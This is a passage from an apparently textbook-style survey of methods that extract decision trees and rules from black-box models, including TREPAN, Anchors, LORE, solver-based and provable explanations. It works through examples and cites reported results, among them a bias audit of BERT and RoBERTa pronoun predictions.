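Suppose 40% of inputs reach one node, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 70% of the time. The tree and network then disagree on 2% of all inputs at the first node and 3% at the second, so TREPAN expands the second node, even though fewer inputs reach it.

A node becomes a leaf, with no further splits, when the network almost certainly gives the same output for every input there. TREPAN keeps querying the network until it either finds an exception or has collected enough identical outputs. Craven calculates the required number as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the largest tolerable share of exceptions and z depends on the required confidence. For 95% confidence that exceptions make up no more than 5%, z is 1.645 and the required number is 52. The tree also stops growing when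 it reaches a size limit, which was 15 splits in the original experiments.

### TREPAN's original results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help start the reading of a gene), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learn trees from the true labels. C4.5 uses single-feature splits, and ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n splits.

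| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees learned from true labels on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all except the promoters dataset. So a small, accurate tree can exist even when ordinary tree learning fails to find it, and a network can help find it by labelling as many new inputs as the learner needs.

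The trees were also small. On the protein data, TREPAN used 10 splits on average and C4.5 used 155. But one m-of-n split can list many conditions, and when Craven and Shavlik counted conditions instead, TREPAN had 36 and C4.5 had 155. On promoters, TREPAN's trees contained about twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

The fidelity scores look less impressive given that two accurate classifiers must agree on most cases. On the voting data, the network is right on 92.2% of cases and C4.5's tree on 89.2%, so they agree on at least 81.4%, even though C4.5 never used the network's outputs. The networks were also small, with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units.

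Craven later tested TREPAN on six datasets, removing one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. This time, TREPAN considered at least 10,000 inputs per split. The extra inputs clearly improved fidelity on three datasets and made little difference on two. On the sixth, which concerned faults in telephone lines, they lowered fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. Craven attributes the drop to dependencies among many of the telephone features, which make inputs misleading when the features are drawn separately. Drawing features separately can expose an irrelevant feature, such as the lender's district, but it can also fit the tree to cases that never occur.

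The m-of-n splits helped most on promoters, where a tree with a single such split had higher fidelity than much larger trees with ordinary splits. Expanding the most promising node first barely affected fidelity, but it lets the analyst stop at any tree size. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) survey later variants, many of which replace the m-of-n splits with ordinary ones, partly because m-of-n splits are hard to use when there are many features.

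### Sampling directly inside a node

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also learn a tree from a model's outputs, but with single-feature splits and a different way of drawing inputs. They first describe the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters have different centres, so the mixture can capture, for example, that people with high incomes tend to have large debts. TREPAN misses such relationships at the top of the tree because it models each feature separately.

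The algorithm then draws inputs that are certain to reach the current node. Suppose 70% of applicants belong to a low-debt cluster and 30% to a high-debt cluster, and the node requires a debt above 9.5. If 10% of the low-debt cluster and 90% of the high-debt cluster meet this condition, the ratio of low-debt to high-debt applicants at the node is 0.07 to 0.27. The algorithm therefore picks the low-debt cluster 21% of the time and the high-debt cluster 79% of the time, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve that satisfies the node's conditions.

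An older method called born-again trees draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the node. If only one input in 1,000 reaches a node, the method needs about a million draws to collect 1,000 usable inputs, so it soon runs short of them deep in the tree.

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees built by CART, a standard algorithm, from the model's outputs for the training examples alone. Their own trees had higher fidelity in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For two random forests, they measured fidelity with the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement. Their trees scored 0.900 against CART's 0.818 on prostate cancer data with 97 patients, and 0.970 against 0.967 on skin disease data with 366 patients.

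They also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that greedy splitting would produce with unlimited queries. This theorem covers only sampling error. Even with unlimited queries, greedy splitting may produce a tree that copies the model poorly, especially if the tree has to be small.

Even the sampling error can remain large in practice. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest with 20,000 samples, two trees had the same condition at only 67% of corresponding nodes on average, compared with 25% for born-again trees. Two analysts could therefore give noticeably different explanations of the same model.

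The trees were still useful for finding mistakes. In the workshop paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same three researchers trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately left in the time until recurrence as a feature. All ten extracted trees used this feature, and six used it for their first split.

A feature's absence from an extracted tree is weaker evidence than its presence. In forests that predicted students' grades, the researchers estimated how much the output changed when they changed the student's recorded gender. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, and the average effect in the corresponding forests was 0.49 points on a 20-point scale. But the other three forests also depended on gender, by 0.25 points on average. Someone who read only those three trees could have wrongly concluded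 that the forests ignored gender.

### How the number of rules grows

A tree with single-feature conditions can only approximate a sloping decision boundary. Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly over debts from 0 to 20 and incomes from 30 to 70. An analyst divides the debt range into k equal strips and uses the best income threshold in each, which takes two rules per strip. The result is a staircase along the lender's sloping line, and its fidelity is 1 − 1/(4k):

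| Strips | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 95% |
| 25 | 50 | 99% |
| 250 | 500 | 99.9% |

Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many rules, and no finite number of rules eliminates it. But two rules are enough if a condition can combine features, as in "income − 2 × debt is at least 30". El Mekkaoui and colleagues call such rules oblique.

A decision tree with oblique conditions can reproduce some networks exactly. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) shows how to build such a tree for networks whose hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive (the unit is then "active") and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are active, the calculation up to the output layer is a single linear formula. The tree therefore tests the hidden units one after another, and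 each leaf contains the formula for one pattern of active and inactive units.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the translation with exclusive-or, a function that is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to add the outputs of two hidden units, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Two units have four patterns:

- If only the first unit is active, x₁ is larger and the output is x₁ − x₂ = 1.
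- If only the second is active, x₂ is larger and the output is x₂ − x₁ = 1.
- If neither is active, the inputs are equal and the output is 0.
- Both cannot be active, because neither input can be larger than the other at the same time.

The algorithm deletes the contradictory pattern and returns three rules, which match the network on every input.

The number of patterns doubles with every hidden unit. The networks in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark experiments had two hidden layers of five units, which allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Forty units allow about 1.1 trillion. Many patterns are contradictory, but this helps less as the number of inputs grows. In a network with one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, the number of patterns that can actually occur is at most

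C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For 40 units, the limit is 821 with two inputs, but about 21 billion with 13 inputs, as many as in the heart disease data. Before simplification, each rule also contains one weighted sum for every hidden unit. An exact translation has perfect fidelity, but for all but the smallest networks nobody could read it.

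Nguyen and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid called Extended C-Net. It learns an ordinary tree from the values in the last hidden layer and translates that tree's conditions back into weighted sums of the inputs. They report that it produced the most compact trees, while the exact translation preserved fidelity better.

### Choosing rules from a forest

A random forest already consists of rules, but there are too many to read. In their experiments, Bonasera and Carrizosa used regression forests with 500 trees of depth 3. Each tree had up to eight paths, giving up to 4,000 rules in total. They aimed to select at most 15.

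They treat the selection as an integer programming problem, an optimisation in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Here each rule has a variable that is 1 if the rule is selected and 0 if it is not. Every training example must satisfy exactly one selected rule, and the number of selected rules must not exceed a limit. Among the selections that meet these requirements, the best one maximises

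λ × total stability − (1 − λ) × total loss.

For a classifier, a rule's loss is the number of training examples it gets wrong. Its stability measures how much it has in common with the other rules in the forest. Two rules with a and b splits, of which s are shared, contribute 2s/(a + b) to each other's stability. A split counts as shared even if the rules follow opposite branches from it. Bonasera and Carrizosa put both quantities on the same scale and set λ to 0.5.

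Suppose the lender trains a tiny forest on the repayment records, and its two trees contain these five rules:

| Tree | Rule | Applicants covered | Errors | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt up to 9.5 and income above 40: approve | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | debt up to 9.5 and income up to 40: refuse | G, H | 0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | debt above 9.5: refuse | E, F, I, J | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | income above 60: approve | A, B | 0 | 1.00 |
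| 2 | income up to 60: refuse | C to J | 2 | 1.00 |

Only two selections cover every applicant exactly once: the three rules of tree 1 and the two rules of tree 2. Each makes two errors, so the rules of tree 1 are chosen because they are more stable. If the limit were two rules, only the rules of tree 2 would qualify. In a real forest, the best selection can mix rules from many trees.

The rules come from the forest, but the loss compares them with the true outcomes, and no term in the objective rewards agreement with the forest's votes. Fidelity therefore has to be checked afterwards. Bonasera and Carrizosa check it partly by counting the trees that share at least one complete rule with the selection. If each of 15 selected rules occurs in only one tree, the selection represents at most 15 of 500 trees, or 3%. They also count the trees that share at least one condition, a much easier test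 to pass.

The requirement that each example satisfy exactly one rule applies only to the training data. A new applicant may satisfy several selected rules, in which case Bonasera and Carrizosa use the one that covers the most training examples. If no rule applies, they predict the most common class, or the average outcome if the task is to predict a number.

### Rules built on prototypes

All of these rules have conditions on input features, which makes them hard to use for images. A 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 input values, and a rule about a few of them would mean little. A 2025 approach learns rules from the activations of ProtoPNet, the network that compares patches of a photograph with stored prototypes. A rule might be "if the similarity to this clay-coloured sparrow's head is above 3 and the similarity to this Brewer's sparrow's head is below 2, predict clay-coloured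 sparrow". The sparrow photograph discussed earlier would satisfy this rule.

Such a rule is short, but it inherits any hidden sensitivity of its prototypes, for example to compression marks.

Another approach from 2025 builds rules around pairs of prototypes from opposite classes, so that each pair accounts for one part of the decision boundary. The lender's model, for example, approves B and refuses I, so the boundary must lie between them. An analyst who queried the model at points along the straight line from I to B would find that the output changes a third of the way along, at an income of about 55.3 and a debt of about 12.7. Between G, whom the model refuses, and D, whom it approves, the output changes at an income of about 39.4 and a debt of about 4.7.

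Rounding slightly towards the approving side gives one rule for each pair:

- if income is at least 55.4 and debt is at most 12.6, approve;
- if income is at least 39.4 and debt is at most 4.6, approve.

If the lender refuses everyone else, these rules match the model on all ten applicants, including D, and never approve anyone the model would refuse. They still miss part of the approving side between the two crossing points. For example, the model approves an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 8, whose score is 34, but neither rule does. Covering that part would take another pair of prototypes and another rule.

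## Extracting a rule for a single prediction

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what that decision was based on. This calls for a local rule, since a description of the whole model would be of little use to the applicant.

### What makes a rule an anchor

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor for an input x as a rule A that is true of x and almost guarantees the model's output, so that changes to any other features rarely matter. They test this on inputs z from a perturbation distribution, which is a stated way of producing altered versions of x. The precision of A is

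precision(A) = P(z and x get the same output, given that z satisfies A).

An analyst who can only query the model has to estimate this from samples. The definition therefore requires only that

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. A rule that repeats every feature of x always passes, but it applies to hardly anyone else. They therefore look for the anchor with the largest coverage, which here means the share of perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule.

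### How the search spends its samples

Suppose an analyst wants an anchor for D, whom the model approves with an income of 45 and a debt of 3. The perturbed applicants have debts spread evenly from 0 to 20 and incomes from 30 to 70, and half of them live in each district. The analyst has to divide the numerical features into ranges before the search starts. D meets the conditions "debt at most 5", "income at least 40" and "lives in the south".

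The search starts with an empty rule and considers each condition as a first addition. It draws perturbed applicants who meet the condition and counts how many of them the model approves. Drawing the same number for every condition would waste queries on hopeless ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm from research on finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. If a share p of n samples agreed with the model's output for x, the true precision could still be any q for which

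n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β.

The table uses β = 3, which is about ln(1/δ). The real algorithm uses a somewhat larger β because it makes many comparisons.

| Condition | True precision | Approved, first 20 samples | Possible range | Approved, 50 samples | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt at most 5 | 87.5% | 17 | 60–97% | 43 | 71–95% |
| income at least 40 | 62.5% | 13 | 38–87% | 31 | 45–77% |
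| lives in the south | 50% | 10 | 25–75% | no further samples | 25–75% |

At each step, the algorithm samples the condition with the highest observed precision and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit is at most 10 percentage points above the leader's lower limit. After 20 samples of each condition, the difference is 87 − 60 = 27 points, so the algorithm continues sampling debt and income. After 50 samples of each, the difference is 6 points, and the algorithm selects debt. It doesn't sample the district condition again after the first 20 samples.

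"Debt at most 5" might still have a precision of 95%, so the search keeps sampling it. If the model approves 87 of 100 applicants, the upper limit on its precision falls to 94% and the condition fails as an anchor. The search then adds a second condition, an income of at least 40. The model approves everyone who meets both conditions, and after 59 approvals in a row the lower limit passes 95%. The anchor is "if debt is at most 5 and income is at least 40, approve", with a coverage of 1/4 × 3/4, or 19%.

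Ribeiro and colleagues make up for the weakness of greedy choices by using beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round instead of one and returns the anchor with the highest coverage. Adding conditions never raises coverage, so the search drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version that looked for the shortest sufficiently precise rule.

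Even a perfect search can only find rules built from the ranges it starts with. The local rule given for D at the beginning, "if income is at least 44 and debt is at most 7, approve", also always matches the model's prediction and covers 23% of these applicants. The search cannot find it because 44 and 7 are not among the thresholds.

### The original evaluation

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on income, rearrest and loan datasets, with three kinds of model for each. On new records, the rules had an average precision of 93% to 99.7%. The researchers also tested LIME, their earlier method, which explains a prediction with a weighted sum of features fitted around the input. LIME's formulas reached a precision of only 66% to 81% when a simulated user applied them to every record.

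That user was a weak baseline, since LIME's formulas are meant only for nearby inputs. The researchers also simulated a user who applied a formula only when it gave a confident answer. They tuned the confidence cut-off on the test data to match the precision of anchors. LIME then had the higher coverage in five of the nine combinations and anchors in four. Anchors have a clearer advantage in that their conditions define where they apply, while a real LIME user would have to guess where a formula holds.

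A single anchor covered between 1% and 29% of records on average. Sets of anchors picked to overlap as little as possible covered more. For one rearrest model, ten such anchors together covered about half of the records, compared with 5% for an average single anchor.

Anchors are least useful near the decision boundary. An income model put one man just above the boundary, with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve features, including his country, race, age range and occupation. A reader learns little from this rule except that almost any change could switch the output.

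### How the neighbourhood changes the rule

"Debt at most 5" failed as an anchor for D because some perturbed applicants had incomes below 40. If all incomes were between 40 and 70, the same condition would have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%, even though the model and D would be unchanged.

The perturbation distribution can also affect whether a rule names a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the rule for applicant A has the single condition "lives in the north". For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues draw whole records and overwrite only the features that the rule fixes. Applied to the lender's ten records, this sets every applicant's district to north, but the model still approves only four, so the condition has a precision of 40%. If the analyst instead draws only real northern applicants, the model approves all three, and the condition appears to be an anchor with 100%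 precision.

However, overwriting features can create inputs that never occur, as TREPAN's separate draws can. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the parts of a beagle photograph named in the rule and pasted them over other pictures. The network still predicted "beagle" when the dog appeared underwater or with a human body. They acknowledge that the distribution of these composites is unrealistic and does not support comparisons between images.

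### LORE: a small tree around one input

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that uses the model's own outputs to guide how it generates inputs near x. A genetic algorithm creates about 1,000 artificial inputs close to x. Half of them should get the same output as x and half a different one, so they cluster near the closest part of the decision boundary.

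The algorithm starts from copies of x. In each of ten rounds, it keeps the fittest copies, swaps some feature values between pairs and replaces others at random. For the half that should share x's output, the fitness of a candidate z is

[z gets the same output as x] + (1 − distance between z and x) − [z is identical to x],

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A candidate at a distance of 0.1 has a fitness of 1.9 with the right output and 0.9 with the wrong one, while an exact copy of x has a fitness of 1. For the other half, "same" becomes "different".

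LORE then fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs for these inputs. The path that x follows through the tree is the rule. LORE also returns counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would lead to a different output. To find them, it searches all the leaves with the opposite output and keeps the paths with the fewest conditions that x fails.

In Guidotti and colleagues' example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 does not get a loan. The rule is "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny". Four paths in the tree lead to a loan. The clerk fails one condition on two of them and two conditions on the others, so LORE returns the two paths with one failed condition, which require either an income above 900 or a different type of job. Counting failed conditions ignores how hard each change is, so a path that required a lower age would count as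 equally close, although the clerk cannot become younger.

Guidotti and colleagues compared ways of generating the neighbourhood on three tabular datasets. Agreement on the neighbourhood is an F₁ score.

| Neighbourhood | Tree gives x the model's output | Agreement on the neighbourhood | Model confirms the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE's genetic algorithm | 96.2% | 0.993 | 58.8% |
| 100 nearest test records | 92.4% | 0.855 | 34.9% |
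| Nearest records plus random inputs | 94.6% | 0.904 | 49.4% |
| The same, with the two outputs balanced | 96.8% | 0.965 | 49.1% |

The agreement scores are hard to compare because each tree was scored on its own neighbourhood, and some neighbourhoods are easier than others. The last column matters more to an applicant. Even with LORE, about four in ten of the suggested changes switched the tree's output but not the model's. An applicant who made one of these changes could be refused again, so it is worth running the model on a counterfactual before showing it to anyone.

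LORE's rules had similar precision to those from Anchors and higher coverage. They were also more stable over ten runs on the same input. For one credit-risk model, the overlap between the features used in different runs was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors, where 1 means every run used the same features.

### Leaving the search to a solver

Anchors and LORE can both miss better rules. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) uses a constraint solver, a general program that searches for the best solution under stated restrictions. The solver receives a set of sampled inputs with the model's outputs and chooses at most k of x's features for the rule. A sample counts as an error if it shares those features with x but has a different output, or if it lacks one of them and has the same output. Counting the second type of error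 discourages very narrow rules.

Koriche and colleagues judged the rules by their empirical precision error, the share of sampled inputs that satisfy the rule but get a different output from x. With at most five features per rule, the solver had a lower error than Anchors on all 25 datasets, and a faster, simplified version did on 24. On Californian housing data, the errors were 9% for the solver, 10% for the simplified version and 52% for Anchors.

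These differences probably overstate the solver's advantage. On one credit dataset, Anchors had an error of 97%. Koriche and colleagues explain that Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a class other than the one the model had given x. The original definition doesn't allow this, so the way they ran the software may partly explain the error.

They also measured the error on uniformly random combinations of yes/no features. A measurement divided into three ranges becomes three such features, exactly one of which should be "yes", so only three of the eight possible combinations are valid. A well-known dataset of iris flowers has four measurements, so about 2% of random combinations describe a possible flower. A rule can be accurate on the other 98% and still be inaccurate for real flowers.

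The solver is also slower than Anchors, which took less than a second per explanation. The full version of the solver typically reached its 60-second limit on more than half of the datasets and returned the best rule it had found by then.

### Words that the model ignores, and words that disappear

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) analysed Anchors on text classifiers simple enough that the important words were known. By default, the official Anchors software replaces each word outside the rule, with probability 1/2, by a meaningless placeholder, whereas the original Anchors paper described replacing words with similar ones.

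Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search with exact precision never includes a word that the model does not use. Dropping such a word shortens the rule without changing its precision, so the search selects the shorter rule. The proof no longer holds when the search estimates precision from samples, because an irrelevant word can appear to raise precision by chance. In 100 runs on a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, the default search returned four anchors that contained it. A feature's presence in an anchor is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the model uses it.

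An anchor can also omit words that the model needs. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, the chance that all four are removed is 1/16, so "good" alone has a precision of 93.75%, which is too low, and the anchor needs both words. With a fifth "very", the chance drops to 1/32, the precision of "good" alone rises to 96.9%, and the anchor no longer includes "very". The shorter rule is correct for nearly all altered copies of this review, but it would mislead someone who applied it to a review that contains "good" but not "very".

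The results are more reassuring for linear classifiers. An exhaustive search adds words roughly in order of weight multiplied by rarity in the dataset, and leaves out words that count against the prediction. The default search followed this order less closely when the classifier was confident, because many short anchors then pass the threshold and the search picks among them more or less at random.

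### Sufficiency and consistency

A rule that explains one applicant's result may also be true of someone whose result has a different explanation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, therefore distinguish two measures:

- Consistency is the share of inputs with the same explanation as x that also get the same output.
- Sufficiency is the share of inputs to which x's explanation applies that get the same output, whatever their own explanations are.

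Suppose the lender explains all six refusals with "lives in the south" and explains D's approval with D's low debt. Everyone who receives the explanation "lives in the south" is refused, so its consistency is 6/6. But D also lives in the south and is approved, so the explanation's sufficiency is only 6/7. An anchor's sufficiency is the same as its precision if both use the same distribution of inputs.

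Dasgupta and colleagues calculated both for a farm worker whom a model placed in the lower of two income groups. They ran Anchors with two precision thresholds:

| Threshold | Test records that satisfy the rule | Of these, same output | Sufficiency | Records given this rule as their explanation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,438 | 7,049 | 0.95 | 2,364 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 1,690 | 1,655 | 0.98 | 53 | 1.0 |

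The stricter rule had three points more sufficiency but less than a quarter of the coverage. One of its three conditions was an upper limit on the record's survey weight, which is the number of people the record represents. This condition may improve precision, but it would mean little to the farm worker.

Both measures depend on having enough repeated explanations. If every input has a unique explanation, a sample contains no two cases with the same explanation to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no method could then distinguish an explainer that is always right from one that is right half the time.

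### Reusing earlier rules

These searches query the model once for every sample, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces the number of queries by storing unfinished rules with a precision of about 80%. For a new input, it finds the most similar earlier one and replaces each condition in its stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. A rule about the word "best" in one film review might become a rule about "nice" in another. The usual search then adds conditions until the rule reaches 95% precision.

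For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small language model from 2024, the average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds on film reviews. For five other models, including random forests and an image network, the method was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast. The reused rules for Llama were slightly worse, averaging 5.4 words instead of 4.3, with a coverage of 9% instead of 10%. Yu and colleagues report a δ of 0.6 for both methods. By the definition of an anchor, this means each rule has to reach the precision threshold with a probability of only 40%, so the times may not carry over to stricter settings.

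### Rules with a proof

However many samples agree with a rule, the next one could be an exception. An abductive explanation excludes this possibility. Koriche and colleagues define it as a set of x's features that fully determines the output, whatever values the other features take. Researchers usually look for a set from which they cannot drop any feature without losing this guarantee.

D's anchor has such a proof. The least favourable applicant who satisfies it has an income of 40 and a debt of 5, scores exactly 30 and is approved, so one subtraction proves that the rule always holds. The 59 samples only made it likely that the rule holds at least 95% of the time. The proof requires the lender's formula, however, whereas Anchors and LORE need only its outputs.

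Finding an abductive explanation is generally NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Koriche and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for decision trees and some other simple models, and that solvers often find explanations quickly for random forests.

Length is harder to fix, because even the shortest proved explanation may be too long to read. For example, suppose a model approves anyone with at least 50 of 100 favourable yes/no features, and an applicant has all 100. A proof has to list 50 of them, since if it listed only 49, the other 51 could all be unfavourable. If each of the other features is favourable half the time, 15 are enough for an anchor with 95% precision. The anchor is much easier to read, but it depends on that assumption about the other features. Even a precise anchor is not always informative about the model, which a separate theorem addresses.

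Proving that a short rule is almost always right is harder still. Even with full access to the model, deciding whether any rule has at most k features and at most a given error is in a class of problems that Koriche and colleagues consider beyond the reach of modern solvers.

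## What can be proved about rules as explanations

A small tree extracted from a model may copy it badly because the search missed a better small tree, or because none exists. Experiments rarely show which is true, but proofs sometimes can.

### Whether a small tree exists

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, start from a classifier with two outputs and a class of simple tests, such as "is income at least t?" for every possible t. They then ask how deep a tree built from these tests must be to copy the classifier. The depth is the largest number of tests on any path, and the error is the share of inputs on which tree and classifier disagree. They use three definitions:

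- The classifier is approximable if, for every distribution of inputs and every error ε above zero, some finite tree has an error of at most ε.
- It is interpretable if, in addition, a single function f(ε) limits the necessary depth. For each distribution, the limit has to hold once ε is small enough.
- It is uniformly interpretable if the limit holds for every distribution and every ε.

The necessary depth could conceivably grow in many ways as ε shrinks, for instance logarithmically for some classifiers and polynomially for others. Bressan and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the tests have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the tests can label in every possible way. It is 1 for income thresholds and 3 for straight lines in a plane. For such tests, exactly one of these statements is true:

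1. The classifier is not approximable.
2. The classifier is approximable, but no function f(ε) limits the depth.
3. A constant depth is enough for every distribution and every error.

The unit ball, a classifier that outputs 1 for points within distance 1 of the origin, illustrates all three cases. In two dimensions the ball is a disc. If the tests use only the horizontal coordinate, every tree gives the points (0, 0) and (0, 2) the same output, although only the first is in the disc. If half of the inputs lie at each point, every tree has an error of 50%, so the disc is not approximable.

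If a tree can use any half-space as a test, which in the plane means checking which side of a straight line a point lies on, it can approximate the disc under any distribution. For example, it can divide the plane into cells around labelled examples and give each cell its example's output. But the more closely the inputs concentrate around the edge of the disc, the more cells the tree needs, and no fixed depth is enough for every distribution.

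In the third case, no inputs fall in a margin between the distances 1 and 1 + μ from the disc's centre. A polygon can then be drawn around the disc within this margin, and a tree can test its sides one by one. A regular polygon with n sides that touch the disc has its corners at a distance of 1/cos(π/n), so 8 sides are enough for a margin of 0.1, 23 for 0.01 and 223 for 0.0001. The tree makes no errors, however the inputs are distributed outside the margin.

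The proof depends on whether some fixed depth can meet a much weaker requirement, such as an error of at most 40%, for every distribution. The second case is that none can. Each depth then fails on some distribution, and for any proposed limit f(ε), a suitable mixture of these distributions is a counterexample.

Suppose instead that some depth d always meets the requirement. For any finite set of inputs, a theorem from game theory guarantees a weighted collection of trees of depth d in which at least 60% of the votes are correct on every input. A fixed number r of trees from this collection still has a correct majority on each of these inputs, and attaching the trees to each other's leaves produces one tree of depth r × d. A sampling argument extends this result from finite sets to all distributions. Neither r nor d depends on the distribution or on ε, so the depth is constant. For tests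 with an infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε.

The lender's formula belongs to the second case when each condition tests a single feature. Imagine 1,000 pairs of applicants along the sloping boundary. The two applicants in a pair have the same debt, but one is just above the line and the other just below. A condition on debt separates no pair, and a condition on income separates at most one. A tree of depth 5 has at most 31 conditions, so it gives both applicants the same output in at least 969 pairs. It is wrong about one applicant in each of those pairs, so its error is at least 48%.

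Rounding the debts would move the formula into the third case. If debts are whole thousands from 0 to 20, a tree can identify the debt with at most five tests and use a sixth to compare the income with the threshold for that debt. This tree matches the formula exactly, but it has 42 leaves, so 42 rules. Even a tree of constant depth can have too many rules to read, since a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves.

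### How many queries a guarantee takes

Bressan and colleagues prove that suitable trees exist, but they do not address how to find them or how many queries this takes. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for trees learned from queries. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of queries, the extracted tree's error is at most ε, so its fidelity is at least 1 − ε.

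A tree with an error above ε agrees with the model on all m random inputs with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the algorithm can choose among |H| trees, the probability that at least one such tree agrees with the model on the whole sample is at most |H| × (1 − ε)ᵐ. The analyst chooses a sample size m large enough that this bound is no larger than δ.

For trees with three splits over 22 yes/no features, Ozaki and colleagues set |H| to 3²², or about 31 billion. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the product falls below δ at 119 queries. Most of these queries are needed because there are so many trees to choose from. An analyst who chose one tree before testing it on fresh inputs would need only 11 agreements in a row for the same guarantee.

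Extracted trees rarely match every query, so Ozaki and colleagues allow up to k mismatches in the sample. Their formula is

m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| (k + 1) ε¹⁻ᵏ / δ) + k] + k.

For the same trees, the formula gives 124 queries if k is 0 and 277 if k is 10. Both are enough, but the formula can give too few for small errors. With ε = 0.01 and no mismatches, it gives 2,187 queries, fewer than the 2,634 required by the argument above.

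Ozaki and colleagues' algorithm, TREPAC, draws the whole sample at the start and grows a tree until at most k mismatches remain or the tree reaches a size limit. TREPAN's extra queries at each node would change the distribution of the sample, so the guarantee would no longer apply as it stands. Ozaki and colleagues also assume that the model is equivalent to one of the |H| trees. In the argument above, this assumption only ensures that a matching tree exists. If the model is too complicated, TREPAC may reach its size limit with more than k mismatches, and the guarantee then doesn't apply to the resulting tree.

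### Gender bias in BERT-type models

Ozaki and colleagues tested TREPAC on two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that fill in missing words. The sentences followed the pattern "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the models had to supply "he" or "she". Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations gave 360 possible sentences.

The trees split mostly on occupation. Among the most frequent rules, "if the occupation is nurse, predict she" made up 50%. Rules that predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers made up 18%, 16% and 12%. These results agree with an earlier study of the same models that used a different rule-learning algorithm. The RoBERTa trees had more mismatches than BERT trees of the same size, which suggests that RoBERTa's pronoun predictions depend on the sentence in a more complicated way than BERT's do.

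The guarantee adds little here. The calculated sample sizes ranged from 124 to 546 queries, so in some settings running the model on all 360 sentences would have taken fewer queries and given the exact fidelity. Small trees also often had too many mismatches to qualify. TREPAC needed 18 splits to match the sample perfectly for all four models, and at least 10 to stay within five mismatches.

The guarantee also allows an error of 20%, while each occupation appears in only 45 of the 360 sentences, or 12.5%. If all sentences are equally likely, a tree could give the wrong pronoun in every sentence about nurses and still satisfy the guarantee. Anyone who wants to rely on the rule about nurses should check its precision on those 45 sentences.

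### Guarantees for short local explanations

Some models have no readable global tree, but a short rule may still explain each prediction. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) studies models with d yes/no features whose combinations are all equally likely. An explanation for an input x is a set of x's features that works like an anchor, and its error is 1 minus its precision.

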